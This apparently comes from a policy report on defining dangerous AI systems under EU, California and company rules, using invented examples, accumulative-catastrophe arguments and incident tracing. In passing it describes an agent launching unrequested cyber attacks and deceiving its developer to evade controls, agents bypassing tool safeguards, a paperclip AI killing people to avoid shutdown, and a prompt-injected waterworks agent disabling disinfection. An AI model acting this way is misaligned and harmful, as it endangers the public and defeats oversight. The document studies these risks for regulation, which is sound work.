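| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological design model | Yes | Probably | Yes | Depends on the level |
| Early-warning classifier | Yes | Unclear | Arguably | No |
| Agent | Not yet | Probably | Yes | Depends on the level |
| Recommender | Depends on the death toll required | Unclear | Probably not | No |
| Grid software | Yes | Yes, if someone assesses all forty grids together | Depends on the list | No |
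| Laboratory model | No | Small but not zero | Yes | Yes |
| Old model | Yes, though not as a but-for cause | Yes, unless the baseline includes the other ten | Yes | Yes if fixed, no if relative |

Only the chatbot gets a plain yes in every column.

### A small model in a listed field

The biological design model is easy to place on a domain list, but a compute threshold would miss it. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. The few specialised models with known training compute used between 10^17 and 10^24 operations. The top of that range is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and the bottom is a billionth of California's.

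A regulator could set a lower threshold for biology, as the US government did in 2023. Its executive order set thresholds of 10^26 operations for AI models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. But even 10^23 is near the top of the range for biological models. It would also be hard to enforce, because the computing power used is often unknown; in another dataset, Epoch AI had estimates for only 163 of 361 biology models. The largest protein language models, which generate sequences, used about ten times as much computing power as the largest specialised models, which predict properties such as a protein's structure. A threshold between the two would not cover a program that only predicts mutations. Epoch AI also thinks that data limits biological models more than computing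 power does, so a count of operations may be a poor guide to their danger at any level.

Changing the number wouldn't bring the program under the main laws. California's law covers only models "designed for generality of output". The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. It allows exceptions in both directions, depending on how general the model is. The Commission can designate a model below the usual threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose.

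Under the company thresholds, this program could meet OpenAI's Critical level without meeting the lower High level. The High level is about helping novices, and a novice could do little with this program. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) notes that users of biological tools often have to work from a command line, prepare the inputs correctly, write their own scripts and interpret technical results. But the Critical level includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, which the program might do for the skilled team. In practice neither level would apply, because OpenAI's policy covers only OpenAI's models.

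On probable contribution, RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 57 advanced biological tools for their potential for misuse. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case assessment. Several Red tools could do things like predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity, which is what the invented program does. The rating isn't an estimate of the chance of a pandemic, since an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it, so the table has "probably" rather than "yes". The other 29 tools got neither rating, so a list of every biological tool would include many of less concern.

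In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead argues that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a different policy. The wording of the current laws supports the second claim, because they were written for general-purpose models.

### False alarms

Nuclear warning systems much simpler than an AI classifier have produced false alarms. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, on November 9, 1979, with a report of a Soviet missile attack. He was about to call President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. According to the archive's documents, warning screens had shown 1,400 missiles heading for North America.

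Congress's audit office, GAO, found that test data had entered the live warning system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* adds that a technician had loaded a training tape, and that investigators could never reproduce the fault that sent its contents to the main warning centres. A faulty computer chip then led to three more incidents, on May 28, June 3 and June 6, 1980.

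None of these incidents led to a launch, though bomber crews started their engines during the 1980 alarms. Time reports that Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter the automated parts of the system might occasionally mislead people, but that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. If he was right, a classifier's mistake could start a war only if people also made serious mistakes. The classifier's mistake could still be a cause of the war, because the leaders in the invented case wouldn't have fired without the warning.

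Judging the risk in advance is much harder. Four incidents without a launch are weak evidence that a launch is unlikely. If each had independently carried a 53% chance of a launch, the chance of no launch in any of the four would still have been about 5% (0.47^4). Any confidence that a launch is unlikely has to come from knowing how the people and procedures work.

The baseline can also change whether a system counts as dangerous. Suppose the older software gave a false alarm every five years and the AI classifier gives one every twenty. The classifier cuts false alarms by three quarters, so its marginal risk is probably negative. But one of the remaining false alarms could still start a war. A regulator who banned every AI system that could contribute to a nuclear war would therefore ban the classifier and keep the more dangerous older software.

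Whether a domain list includes the classifier depends on how one reads "nuclear". The EU code's entry on weapons includes accidents, and a war that starts from a false alarm is arguably an accident. But the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". California's list includes expert-level help with the "release" of a nuclear weapon. A warning of incoming missiles arguably helps a commander decide to release one, although that stretches the phrase. California's law wouldn't cover the classifier anyway, because it isn't a foundation model, and the exclusion for lawful federal activity would probably apply too.

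### Weak systems that many people rely on

Grid software can cause great harm without being clever or malicious. In August 2003, a software fault stopped the alarms in the control room of an Ohio power company, and the operators didn't realise how serious the problem was as power lines touched overgrown trees and switched off. The resulting blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The software, which wasn't AI, was one of several causes, along with the trees and the operators' mistakes.

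Sharing software makes it more likely that all forty grids will fail in the same year, and testing one grid would not reveal this. Suppose each grid has a 1% chance of a serious software failure in any year, whether the grids run forty different programs or one. The expected number of failures is 0.4 a year in both cases. The chance that all forty fail in the same year is practically zero (0.01^40) if the programs are independent, but 1% if the grids share one program whose faults affect them all.

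The EU code's four risks don't cover a faulty update. The AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes critical infrastructure, so it could cover the grid software once the duties for those uses take effect. California's definition excludes the grid software, like the AI system at the chemical plant, because the harm came from a mistake.

Counting users wouldn't identify the grid software either. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has a high impact because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. The grid software has forty customers and perhaps a few hundred operators, though millions of people depend on it. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge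 that models in infrastructure may also pose systemic risk, but don't study them.

The recommender has plenty of reach. Röttger and colleagues argue that a widely used model can gradually change what a society believes even if it isn't very capable, and that this is almost certainly happening already, but they also write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". As a rough test, suppose the recommender persuades 1% of its 200 million users to refuse the vaccine, half of those 2 million people catch the disease, and 1% of the infected die. That is 10,000 deaths, or 200 times California's figure of 50. Even if the disease killed everyone who caught it, the toll would be one million. It could be higher, because the calculation leaves out people whom the unvaccinated infect. Still, on these figures Röttger and colleagues seem right about a *global* catastrophe, unless the recommender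 changes far more people's behaviour.

It is also hard to say what people would have read without the recommender. If 0.8% of users would have refused the vaccine anyway because of what their friends told them, the recommender accounts for only 2,000 of the 10,000 deaths. Before the epidemic, an assessor would have to guess that percentage as well as the disease and the false claims.

The EU code's entry on manipulation is about *strategically* distorting what people believe. The recommender only favours posts that get clicks, so the entry probably doesn't fit, and the code doesn't apply to recommenders anyway. (A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require the largest platforms to assess risks to public health from their recommendation systems.)

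The AI Act is unclear about whether general-purpose models that are weak but widely used present systemic risks. One of its recitals says a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact on the market because of its reach. But the Act's definition requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Röttger and colleagues think the law allows regulators to take reach into account, but a company with a weak but popular chatbot could argue that the definition matters more than the recital.

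### Permissions, tendencies and locked doors

The agent matches California's wording almost exactly because it carries out cyber attacks with no meaningful human oversight, but its developer might not have to report the attacks. The attacks haven't injured anyone, so they would count as a critical safety incident only if the agent had also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU code has a lower bar for some events. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

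Whether the agent passes a capability threshold depends on which level is used. Breaking into a dozen ordinary companies doesn't show that it could break into many well-protected critical systems, the ability that OpenAI's Critical level requires. This agent is worrying because it attacks without being asked and has the internet access to do so. The European Commission makes some allowance for this by saying that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as posing systemic risk.

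The laboratory model has dangerous abilities, but few people have access to it. If there were a 0.5% chance each year that thieves would steal its weights, and a 2% chance that a stolen copy would then lead to a catastrophe, the annual risk from theft would be 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Misuse by employees and escape from the laboratory would add to this. The same model could pose a much higher risk if the company sold access to millions of people.

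That makes it reasonable to require good security for the laboratory model, but less reasonable to treat it like a product on sale. California's law partly makes this distinction. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer must assess the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must normally send summaries of these assessments to the state every three months. But it must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party. Giving outside experts access mainly to test the model doesn't count as deployment.

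Whether the EU's rules apply depends on what the employees do with the model. The Commission says that a company places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only does experiments would seem not to meet this definition, but it might if it wrote essential code for the company's public chatbot.

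### When the answer changes but the system doesn't

The old model's status depends heavily on its competitors, as it would under any relative threshold. Suppose it passed the EU's compute threshold in 2025. If another company trained an identical model in 2028, that company could argue that its model did not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agreed, the extra duties for the new model would end.

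California's yearly review could have a similar effect if the legislature responded by raising the compute threshold. Measuring marginal risk against a baseline that includes the other ten models could also have a similar effect.

A system's classification after the event is unstable for a different reason. The chatbot's classification changed once the pandemic it contributed to had killed millions of people, though nobody had changed its code.

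Sometimes a system's classification should change even though the system itself has not. The Frontier Model Forum reports recent tests in which AI agents could already choose and operate several biological tools. An agent might therefore let a novice use the biological design model, which previously only experts could operate. The model would then be more dangerous because such agents had become available. A good definition would account for that change but not for a competitor's higher test score.

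Capability thresholds produce the most serious errors here, because they miss the classifier, the recommender and the grid software. All three have modest abilities but are dangerous because people rely on them so much. Including the laboratory model seems a less serious error, since the company would mostly be paying for tests and security it ought to have anyway.

### Using two kinds of definition together

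A law could use a causal statement for its aim and something easier to check as the trigger for its duties. Suppose its aim is to stop AI systems from materially contributing to events that kill more than a million people. How many of the eight systems it covers depends on the trigger:

- With a threshold of 10^26 operations for general-purpose models, it covers the chatbot, the agent and the laboratory model, assuming their training used that much. It misses the other five.
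- If a system has to be in a listed domain *and* pass a fixed capability threshold, it covers the chatbot, the laboratory model and the old model. The agent and the biological design model might escape because of the threshold.
- If either condition is enough, it covers all five of those systems, and perhaps the classifier if the list includes nuclear accidents. It still misses the recommender and the grid software.

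The third version seems best for preventing catastrophes, but it also covers a lot of harmless biology software. The causal aim can help exclude that software if developers are allowed to argue that their systems couldn't materially contribute to a catastrophe. The EU has a similar procedure, in which a company whose model passes the compute threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. California's law has no such procedure.

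An exemption can only remove systems, so a regulator would also need the power to add those that the trigger missed. The Commission has this power for general-purpose models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. To cover the grid software, the power would have to extend to specialised systems and be based on their possible contribution to a catastrophe. That would bring back the problem of applying a causal definition in advance, but only for the few systems the regulator chose to examine.

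A simpler solution is to add a trigger based on reliance. The law could cover any AI system whose failure might disable critical infrastructure or mislead people who control nuclear weapons. This would cover the grid software and the classifier even if they scored poorly on capability tests. Anthropic's usage threshold is a precedent.

The definition would still not cover the recommender. Adding every system with more than 100 million users would cover it, but would also bring in map and music apps. Their developers could ask for exemptions, and the regulator would have to decide which apps might matter in a future emergency.

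### Checking again after release

Some of these mistakes come from classifying a system only once. RAND is developing a service that would keep reassessing biological tools. Automated searches would find new tools, a language model would help screen them, and experts would review the ones that matter most. Developers could also enter a model's features and their release plans into a calculator to estimate its risk, though RAND says the estimate wouldn't be a safety certificate.

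For the biological design model, reassessment would be most useful when a new agent that could operate it came out. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing agents and biological tools in combination, because testing either alone may not reveal the danger. It also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a tool are unlikely to be enough, since an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them.

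This would be a lot to ask of universities, which Epoch AI found produce the vast majority of biological models. Only 2.5% of the models in its database, or about 30, had a documented risk assessment, and 60% of those were leading language models such as GPT-5.2, leaving about a dozen assessments for all the rest. A central body like RAND's could do much of the work, but developers would need to tell it about changes it couldn't see from outside.

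The grid software should be reassessed as more grids adopt it, because a failure that might be a local emergency at one grid could be a catastrophe at forty. The supplier knows how many customers it has, so it could easily report when the software reached, say, a tenth of a country's electricity supply.

Near misses are another good reason to reassess a system, although the NORAD alarms suggest that reassessment has limits. GAO expected the changes made after the alarms to prevent similar errors. But keeping test data out of the live system wouldn't have stopped the chip failure seven months later, and the 1979 fault was hard to rule out because nobody could reproduce it. Reassessment works best if it covers the whole warning process, including what the officers do when the classifier is wrong.

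Modified models are a harder problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Retraining the old model to stop refusing dangerous requests might take less than 1%. The original developer might never find out, and couldn't recall the copies if it did. Reassessment could still help DNA suppliers decide which orders to look out for and health agencies decide which viruses to prepare for.

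The obvious time to reassess the recommender is when a government declares a public health emergency. Its developer could then check which claims the system was spreading instead of predicting them. But a law would already have to cover the recommender, and the developer would have to act before too many people had refused the vaccine.

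## Catastrophes that no single system causes

Some possible catastrophes would result from many AI systems each contributing a little. The eight invented systems are different, because an assessor could examine each one alone and ask what it might do.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. On the decisive route, one extremely powerful AI causes the catastrophe abruptly. The paper's main example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI takes over factories and energy supplies for this purpose, and it kills people because they might switch it off. On the accumulative route, many weaker AI systems cause smaller disruptions over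 a long period. These disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes it to collapse.

A causal definition is easy to apply to the decisive route, because the catastrophe would not have happened without one particular system. The accumulative route is more like climate change, where many minor emissions add up to a large total.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this kind of catastrophe with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it hard for people to agree on what is true, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyber attack cuts the power on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash, distrust hinders efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

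Her argument has roughly five premises:

1. Many different AI systems cause disruptions that are each limited in size.
2. The economy, politics and the military depend on one another, so a disruption in one can spread to the others.
3. Disruptions from different AI systems amplify one another as they spread.
4. As the damage builds up, society becomes less able to correct itself.
5. Once society is weak enough, even a modest shock can cause a collapse from which it can't recover.

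If all five are true, AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if no single AI system poses an existential threat. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker argument about catastrophic rather than existential risk. This version is easier to defend because the collapse need not be permanent, and it is the one that matters for defining global catastrophe.

Her scenario doesn't support the fifth premise very well. A blackout across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so we can't tell from it how much the earlier weakening mattered. A scenario that started with a small shock would test the premise better.

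### Do disruptions build up or fade away?

The argument depends most on the third premise. If society absorbs each disruption before the next one arrives, the damage never builds up and the last two premises don't apply.

In a simple model, society's resilience starts at a maximum of 100 points, each disruption removes one point, and institutions can repair up to ten points a year. With eight disruptions a year, the score stays at 100 forever. With twelve, it falls by two points a year and reaches zero after 50 years. To add the fourth premise, suppose instead that institutions can repair up to a tenth of the current score each year. Eight disruptions a year still do no lasting damage, but twelve now bring the score to zero in 19 years, because every loss also reduces later repairs.

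Nobody knows the real numbers, and a single score is crude. But the model shows why a good record of coping with shocks is limited evidence. A society that has absorbed eight disruptions a year for decades has not shown that it could absorb twelve. The model also shows why it would be hard to blame a particular system. Preventing any two of the twelve disruptions would stop the decline, so no particular two can be singled out as the cause.

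Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, report that connections between countries and industries help the world absorb small shocks, because resources can flow to wherever there is a shortage, but also allow large failures to spread. They borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If each loose ladder has a 5% chance of falling in a storm, about five will fall on average. If someone ties them together and the chance drops to 1%, most storms will do no damage, but one in a hundred will bring down every ladder.

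Connections help to absorb small shocks, which is a problem for Kasirzadeh because the disruptions in her argument start small. She has to explain how they could leave society permanently weaker. Arnscheidt and colleagues mention two trends that could do this, a loss of diversity and a growing dependence on complicated technology. As an example of lost diversity, if every bank used the same AI model to judge loans, they might all make the same mistake in the same week. Neither trend looks like a disruption while it is happening. An accumulative catastrophe may therefore be more believable if it begins with years in which AI works well and people come to rely on it.

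Small events can have large effects, though the world often recovers. In 2021 a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, gives the "flash crash" of 2010 as an example of harm from interacting programs. Trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People reversed the damage afterwards, but Critch and Russell warn that this might not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

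One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but weaker evidence that it leads to collapse, since the world economy survived. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that every step from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own argument. For instance, evidence that AI can disrupt markets does not show that governments could not intervene or that survivors could not rebuild.

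Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to model these interactions and check the models against historical data. She also writes that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one. That may be true, but the claim is modest because there is little direct evidence about either route.

### Two hundred small risks

A rule applied to one system at a time can miss a large total risk even if the systems don't interact. Suppose 200 AI systems each add an independent 0.01% chance of a global catastrophe every year. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 1.98% a year (1 − 0.9999^200) and about 18% over ten years. A rule that covers only systems adding 0.1% or more would cover none of them.

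In this example, one identifiable system would still have caused any catastrophe that happened, and the rule fails only because it does not cover that system beforehand. The problem is worse when systems interact. Suppose instead that each system is harmless alone, but every pair adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, perhaps because one system produces false news and the other trades on it. 200 systems form 19,900 pairs, so the total risk is almost the same as before.

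| | Independent systems | Systems dangerous only in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk with 1 system | 0.01% | 0 |
| Annual risk with 100 systems | 1.00% | 0.49% |
| Annual risk with 200 systems | 1.98% | 1.97% |
| Annual risk with 400 systems | 3.92% | 7.67% |
| Reduction from withdrawing 1 of the 200 | 0.0098 points | 0.0195 points |
| That reduction multiplied by 200 | 1.96 points | 3.9 points |

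The separate contributions add up to roughly the total for the independent systems, but not for the pairs. Testing each system alone and adding the results gives zero. Withdrawing each system in turn and adding the reductions gives about twice the true total, because every pair is counted once for each of its members. Doubling the number of systems nearly quadruples the risk, so a regulator who had seen the first 100 introduced safely would badly underestimate the risk of adding 300 more. One could divide the total equally, as with the five equivalent models, but each share would still be far below 0.1%.

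Kasirzadeh made a similar criticism of company safety policies in 2024. Anthropic's first policy was about catastrophes caused by "an AI model", and she pointed out that a family of models could exceed a risk limit that none of them exceeds alone. This could happen if an attacker combines models that are each safe. For example, a very capable model might refuse to write a complete cyber attack but still write several harmless-looking parts of it. A weaker model that never refuses anything could then put the parts together. It could also happen if automation spreads through many industries at once, as in her accumulative scenario.

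Anthropic has since rewritten that policy, but the capability levels that companies use still mostly describe what one model can do. Kasirzadeh suggests building simulators to predict how several models would behave together. She warns that simulation results would be hard to apply to the real world and that simulators should not be the only safeguard.

### AI as one contributor among others

A contribution to catastrophe can be hard to classify even when it isn't small, as with military AI. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) ask whether AI weapons could cause a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years.

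The obvious candidates for causing a catastrophe collectively are autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human operator. One estimate assumes small armed drones that cost $100 each. If half of the drones fail and delivery doubles the cost, causing 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones and $40 million. At the same rate, a million casualties would take two million drones and $400 million.

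Many governments could afford that. Making the drones would be harder. A 2019 forecast expected the world's militaries to buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, so Maas and colleagues doubted that autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe in the near future unless political, economic or technological conditions changed. Armies have bought far more small drones since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so production is probably much less of a limit now.

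Maas and colleagues are more worried that AI could make nuclear war more likely. Nuclear weapons would directly cause the deaths, and by one estimate the US war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people. In 2023, few states seemed interested in letting AI order a launch, but AI could contribute much less directly. It might run the electricity grid that a command centre relies on, or the computers that supply its intelligence. A third country could start a war between two others by using AI tools to break into one side's command system. AI might also speed up a conflict, leaving leaders less time to check whether an attack is real.

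Maas and colleagues point out that leaders who believe a rival has powerful military AI may make rushed decisions even if the rival has not deployed it. If this led to war, the belief would be one of the causes, but there would be no working AI system to classify as dangerous.

A definition limited to AI weapons would include the drones but miss the software in the electricity grid, although Maas and colleagues consider the nuclear route the more dangerous of the two. The but-for test can include the grid software, since the war might not have happened if the software had not failed. However, such a system is hard to identify beforehand because it looks like any other civilian software.

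Arnscheidt and colleagues offer a way to look for these less obvious contributions by separating four things that add to the risk of global catastrophe. A hazard is the event or process that starts the harm. Vulnerability is whatever makes society likely to suffer badly from it. Amplification is the process by which the damage grows. Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change, for example after a collapse.

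Suppose farms across several continents rely on AI to decide what to plant and when, and after 20 years few farmers can manage without it. A solar storm then knocks out the data centres. The storm is the hazard, and the farmers' dependence on AI is a vulnerability. Frightened governments ban food exports, which amplifies the shortage. Recovery will be slower if nobody remembers the older methods well enough to teach them, a latent risk that has been growing for 20 years. Because the AI never gave bad advice, anyone looking only for AI systems that might *start* a disaster would have judged it safe.

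### When nobody in particular is responsible

Critch and Russell sort harms by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted together, and whether they meant to cause harm. In most of their types, the technology has an identifiable creator, who may have misjudged its effects, not cared about them, or lost control of it to criminals. But in the first type, which they call "diffusion of responsibility", no single institution is primarily responsible for the technology that does the harm.

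Their main illustration is a story about a "production web". Many companies sell software that helps managers, and it works so well that it gradually replaces them. Companies that keep human workers fall behind and fail. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until a group of them can mine, build, transport and manufacture without human help. At first nearly everyone is better off. But the companies pursue goals such as profit and market share, and eventually they use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. By then people depend on them for basic needs, so shutting them down would also be a disaster.

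No single program in this story is especially dangerous. A regulator who tested one of the management programs would find that it gave good business advice.

Finding the system that caused a catastrophe and finding who is responsible for it are separate tasks. In another of their stories, employers use a free algorithm to avoid hiring anyone who seems likely to be arrested. Some of the people they reject can't find work and turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm to choose suspects, and the resulting arrests make its predictions look right. Here there is a single system, but responsibility is spread over thousands of employers and police officers. Conversely, if one company ran all 200 systems in the earlier example, there would be one responsible party but no single system that passed the threshold.

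In a related argument, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) claims that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI fills more and more of these roles, people lose much of their influence, even if no AI system ever seizes power. Changes in one area also speed up changes in another, as when companies use their economic power to influence politics. The paper argues that this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

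That last step is the easiest to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing about disempowerment in general, note that handing decisions to AI does not by itself make the loss of control permanent. People may still have the right to take decisions back, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A government that lets AI assess everyone's taxes can return the work to people if it still employs some who know how to do it.

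Defenders can reply that competition makes such options too expensive to keep, as it does for the companies in the production web that hold on to their human workers. This reply is fairly convincing for companies but less so for governments, which can require by law that every company in a country keep human staff, so that none loses to a domestic rival for doing so. Competition between countries would still be a problem, since each might fear falling behind the others. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore seems stronger as an account of how people could lose influence than as proof that they could never regain it.

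### If small contributions count, almost everything does

These cases pose a dilemma for a causal definition. If it counts small contributions, almost every AI system qualifies. For example, an accounting program puts a few people out of work, and a spam filter makes an office slightly more dependent on software. If it doesn't count them, an accumulative catastrophe could happen without any AI system counting as relevant to it.

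One could accept the second result. A definition of dangerous AI systems doesn't have to cover every way AI might harm the world, and laws on employment, competition and infrastructure may be better suited to slow changes. This position is reasonable as long as nobody takes an empty list of dangerous systems to mean that AI poses no danger.

The dilemma may also be less severe than in the 200-system example, because real contributions are rarely equal. Arnscheidt and colleagues report that 78 fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of all carbon dioxide emissions so far. If ten of the 200 systems accounted for 70% of the total risk, each of those ten would add about 0.14% a year. The rule with the 0.1% threshold would then cover all ten, and therefore most of the risk.

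When many AI systems each contribute a small and equal amount to a catastrophe, food safety is a useful comparison. Critch and Russell point out that tiny amounts of lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health, although nobody would notice the lead in any one meal. Because scientists know that lead is the harmful ingredient, regulators can limit it in all food without having to show that a particular meal made someone ill. To regulate AI in the same way, someone would first have to find out what it is about the systems that causes the harm.

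### Defining something larger than one system

The most direct solution is to apply the causal test to a group of systems. Together, the 200 systems add almost 2% a year, far above the 0.1% threshold. But any eleven of them would also pass, and so would one dangerous system grouped with ten spam filters. The systems in a group therefore need to be connected, for example by a shared supplier, the same underlying model or regular interaction. A system should also belong to the group only if removing it would lower the group's risk, in line with Halpern and Pearl's requirement that a cause contain nothing superfluous.

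Clymer and colleagues' macrosystem is already a group of this kind, but which systems it includes depends on who owns them, as with models A and B.

A regulator could instead define a practice or a market, such as fully automated share trading or the use of arrest predictions in hiring. The rule would apply to everyone who takes part, however small their role. A stock exchange that halts trading whenever prices fall too quickly doesn't need to know which algorithm started the fall. Critch and Russell go further and propose that one or more institutions should oversee the whole "algorithmic economy" and check, among other things, whether humanity could still shut it down or redirect it. That is probably the most important check for the production web, and it can't be done by testing a single program.

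Kasirzadeh proposes a less centralized approach, in which separate bodies would watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. A central authority would oversee the most advanced AI. The sector bodies would still need to know how much accumulated damage is too much, and she acknowledges that researchers don't yet have good methods for determining this.

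The remaining option is to define systems by their role in a critical function, like the reliance trigger that would cover the grid software and the early-warning classifier. An official can check a system's role before anything goes wrong by asking what would happen if the system stopped working. This definition would also include the farming AI, which never gives bad advice. The definition's limits are less clear in the nuclear case. If the software that runs a command centre's electricity grid counts, it isn't obvious whether the software that schedules the grid's repairs should too.

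| What the definition picks out | The 2010 flash crash | The production web | The farming AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system with a large contribution | No | No | Only if most farms use the same one |
| A group of interacting systems | Yes | Yes | Not if each farm's system works alone |
| A practice or market | Yes | Yes, if someone notices the pattern in time | Yes |
| A role in a critical function | Arguably | Only once people depend on it | Yes |

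A definition based on a practice handles these three examples best, but mainly because we already know which practice was to blame. Before the flash crash, a regulator would have had to pick automated trading from thousands of other uses of software. Regulators need less foresight to use a definition based on critical functions, because people already know that they need food and electricity. But that definition would not cover slower damage through ordinary jobs, since no single accounting program performs a critical function.

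Whichever option a legislature chose, it would have to avoid the words "single incident", which limit the definition of catastrophic risk in the three US state laws. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the blackout might count as one incident, but the years of lost jobs and growing distrust would not, even though they helped turn the blackout into a collapse. Restoring the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" from California's July 2025 draft wouldn't help much, because 200 unrelated companies don't share a scheme the way a gang planning a series of attacks does. The production web might not involve any incident until somebody tried to switch it off.

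## Tracing harm back through deployed systems

Even when one AI system does all the damage, an investigator has to prove it by working backwards from the harm, and each step depends on a record that somebody kept. If a record is missing, nobody can prove that the system caused the harm, even if it did.

### One harmful act, link by link

Suppose a waterworks uses an AI agent to answer email and adjust equipment. The agent turns off disinfection for a town's water supply, and 300 people fall ill.

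The nearest cause is a tool call, which is an instruction an agent sends to another program. The waterworks' log shows the command came from the agent's account at 2:14 a.m. If the night engineer shares that account, the log doesn't show which of them sent it.

The command passed through the agent software, which connects the model to its tools. The model might have output a command to turn off an alarm, which a bug in the software changed into a command to turn off the disinfection. If the software worked properly, the investigator next checks the model's input. Suppose this included an email with a hidden instruction to shut off the disinfection. The investigator then has to find out why the model followed it. A contractor had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the waterworks' own records, which might have made it too likely to follow instructions. Or the base model might have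 followed such emails even before the fine-tuning, perhaps because its developer had rewarded it in training for following every instruction in its input. The person who sent the email and the manager who let the agent control the disinfection without needing approval also contributed to the harm.

Several of these can be but-for causes at once. The water would have stayed safe if no one had sent the email, if the model had ignored it, or if the command had needed an engineer's approval.

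*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts such causes into three groups. System factors, such as training data and agent software, stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information in a particular case. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent notices, understands, decides or acts, though the term doesn't imply that the agent has a mind like ours. These errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. The table applies the paper's recommendations on record-keeping to the waterworks.

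| Link | Record that would show the cause | Who holds it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Commands, replies, and the state of the equipment before and after | The waterworks | New entries overwrite the log |
| Agent software | What went into and came out of each component, and the software version | The software supplier | An update replaces the version that ran that night |
| Prompt and context | Everything the model read, its written reasoning and its answers | Whoever runs the model | The company deletes it for privacy, or never stores it |
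| Fine-tuned model | The extra training data, and copies of the model from before and after | The contractor | The contractor keeps only the latest copy |
| Base model | The exact version, and a way to run it | The developer, or anyone who downloaded it | The developer retires it, or users alter their copies |
| Training choices | Training data, feedback, methods and a log of changes | The developer | Nobody wrote down what changed or why |
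| People | Permissions, contracts, instructions and messages | The waterworks, its suppliers and the sender | Staff leave, or the sender stays anonymous |

At least four organisations hold these records, and none of them has the whole chain.

### Why a log may be missing or not enough

Companies have good privacy reasons for deleting what users type. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. If doctors took five weeks to connect the illnesses with the water, the model's written reasoning might already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer in riskier settings, such as when an agent can spend a user's money or processes material about weapons.

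Harm is harder to trace when a model's weights have been downloaded. If the waterworks runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer has no log of what happened. The waterworks can keep its own log and show it to investigators, but a criminal who runs the same model has good reason not to keep one.

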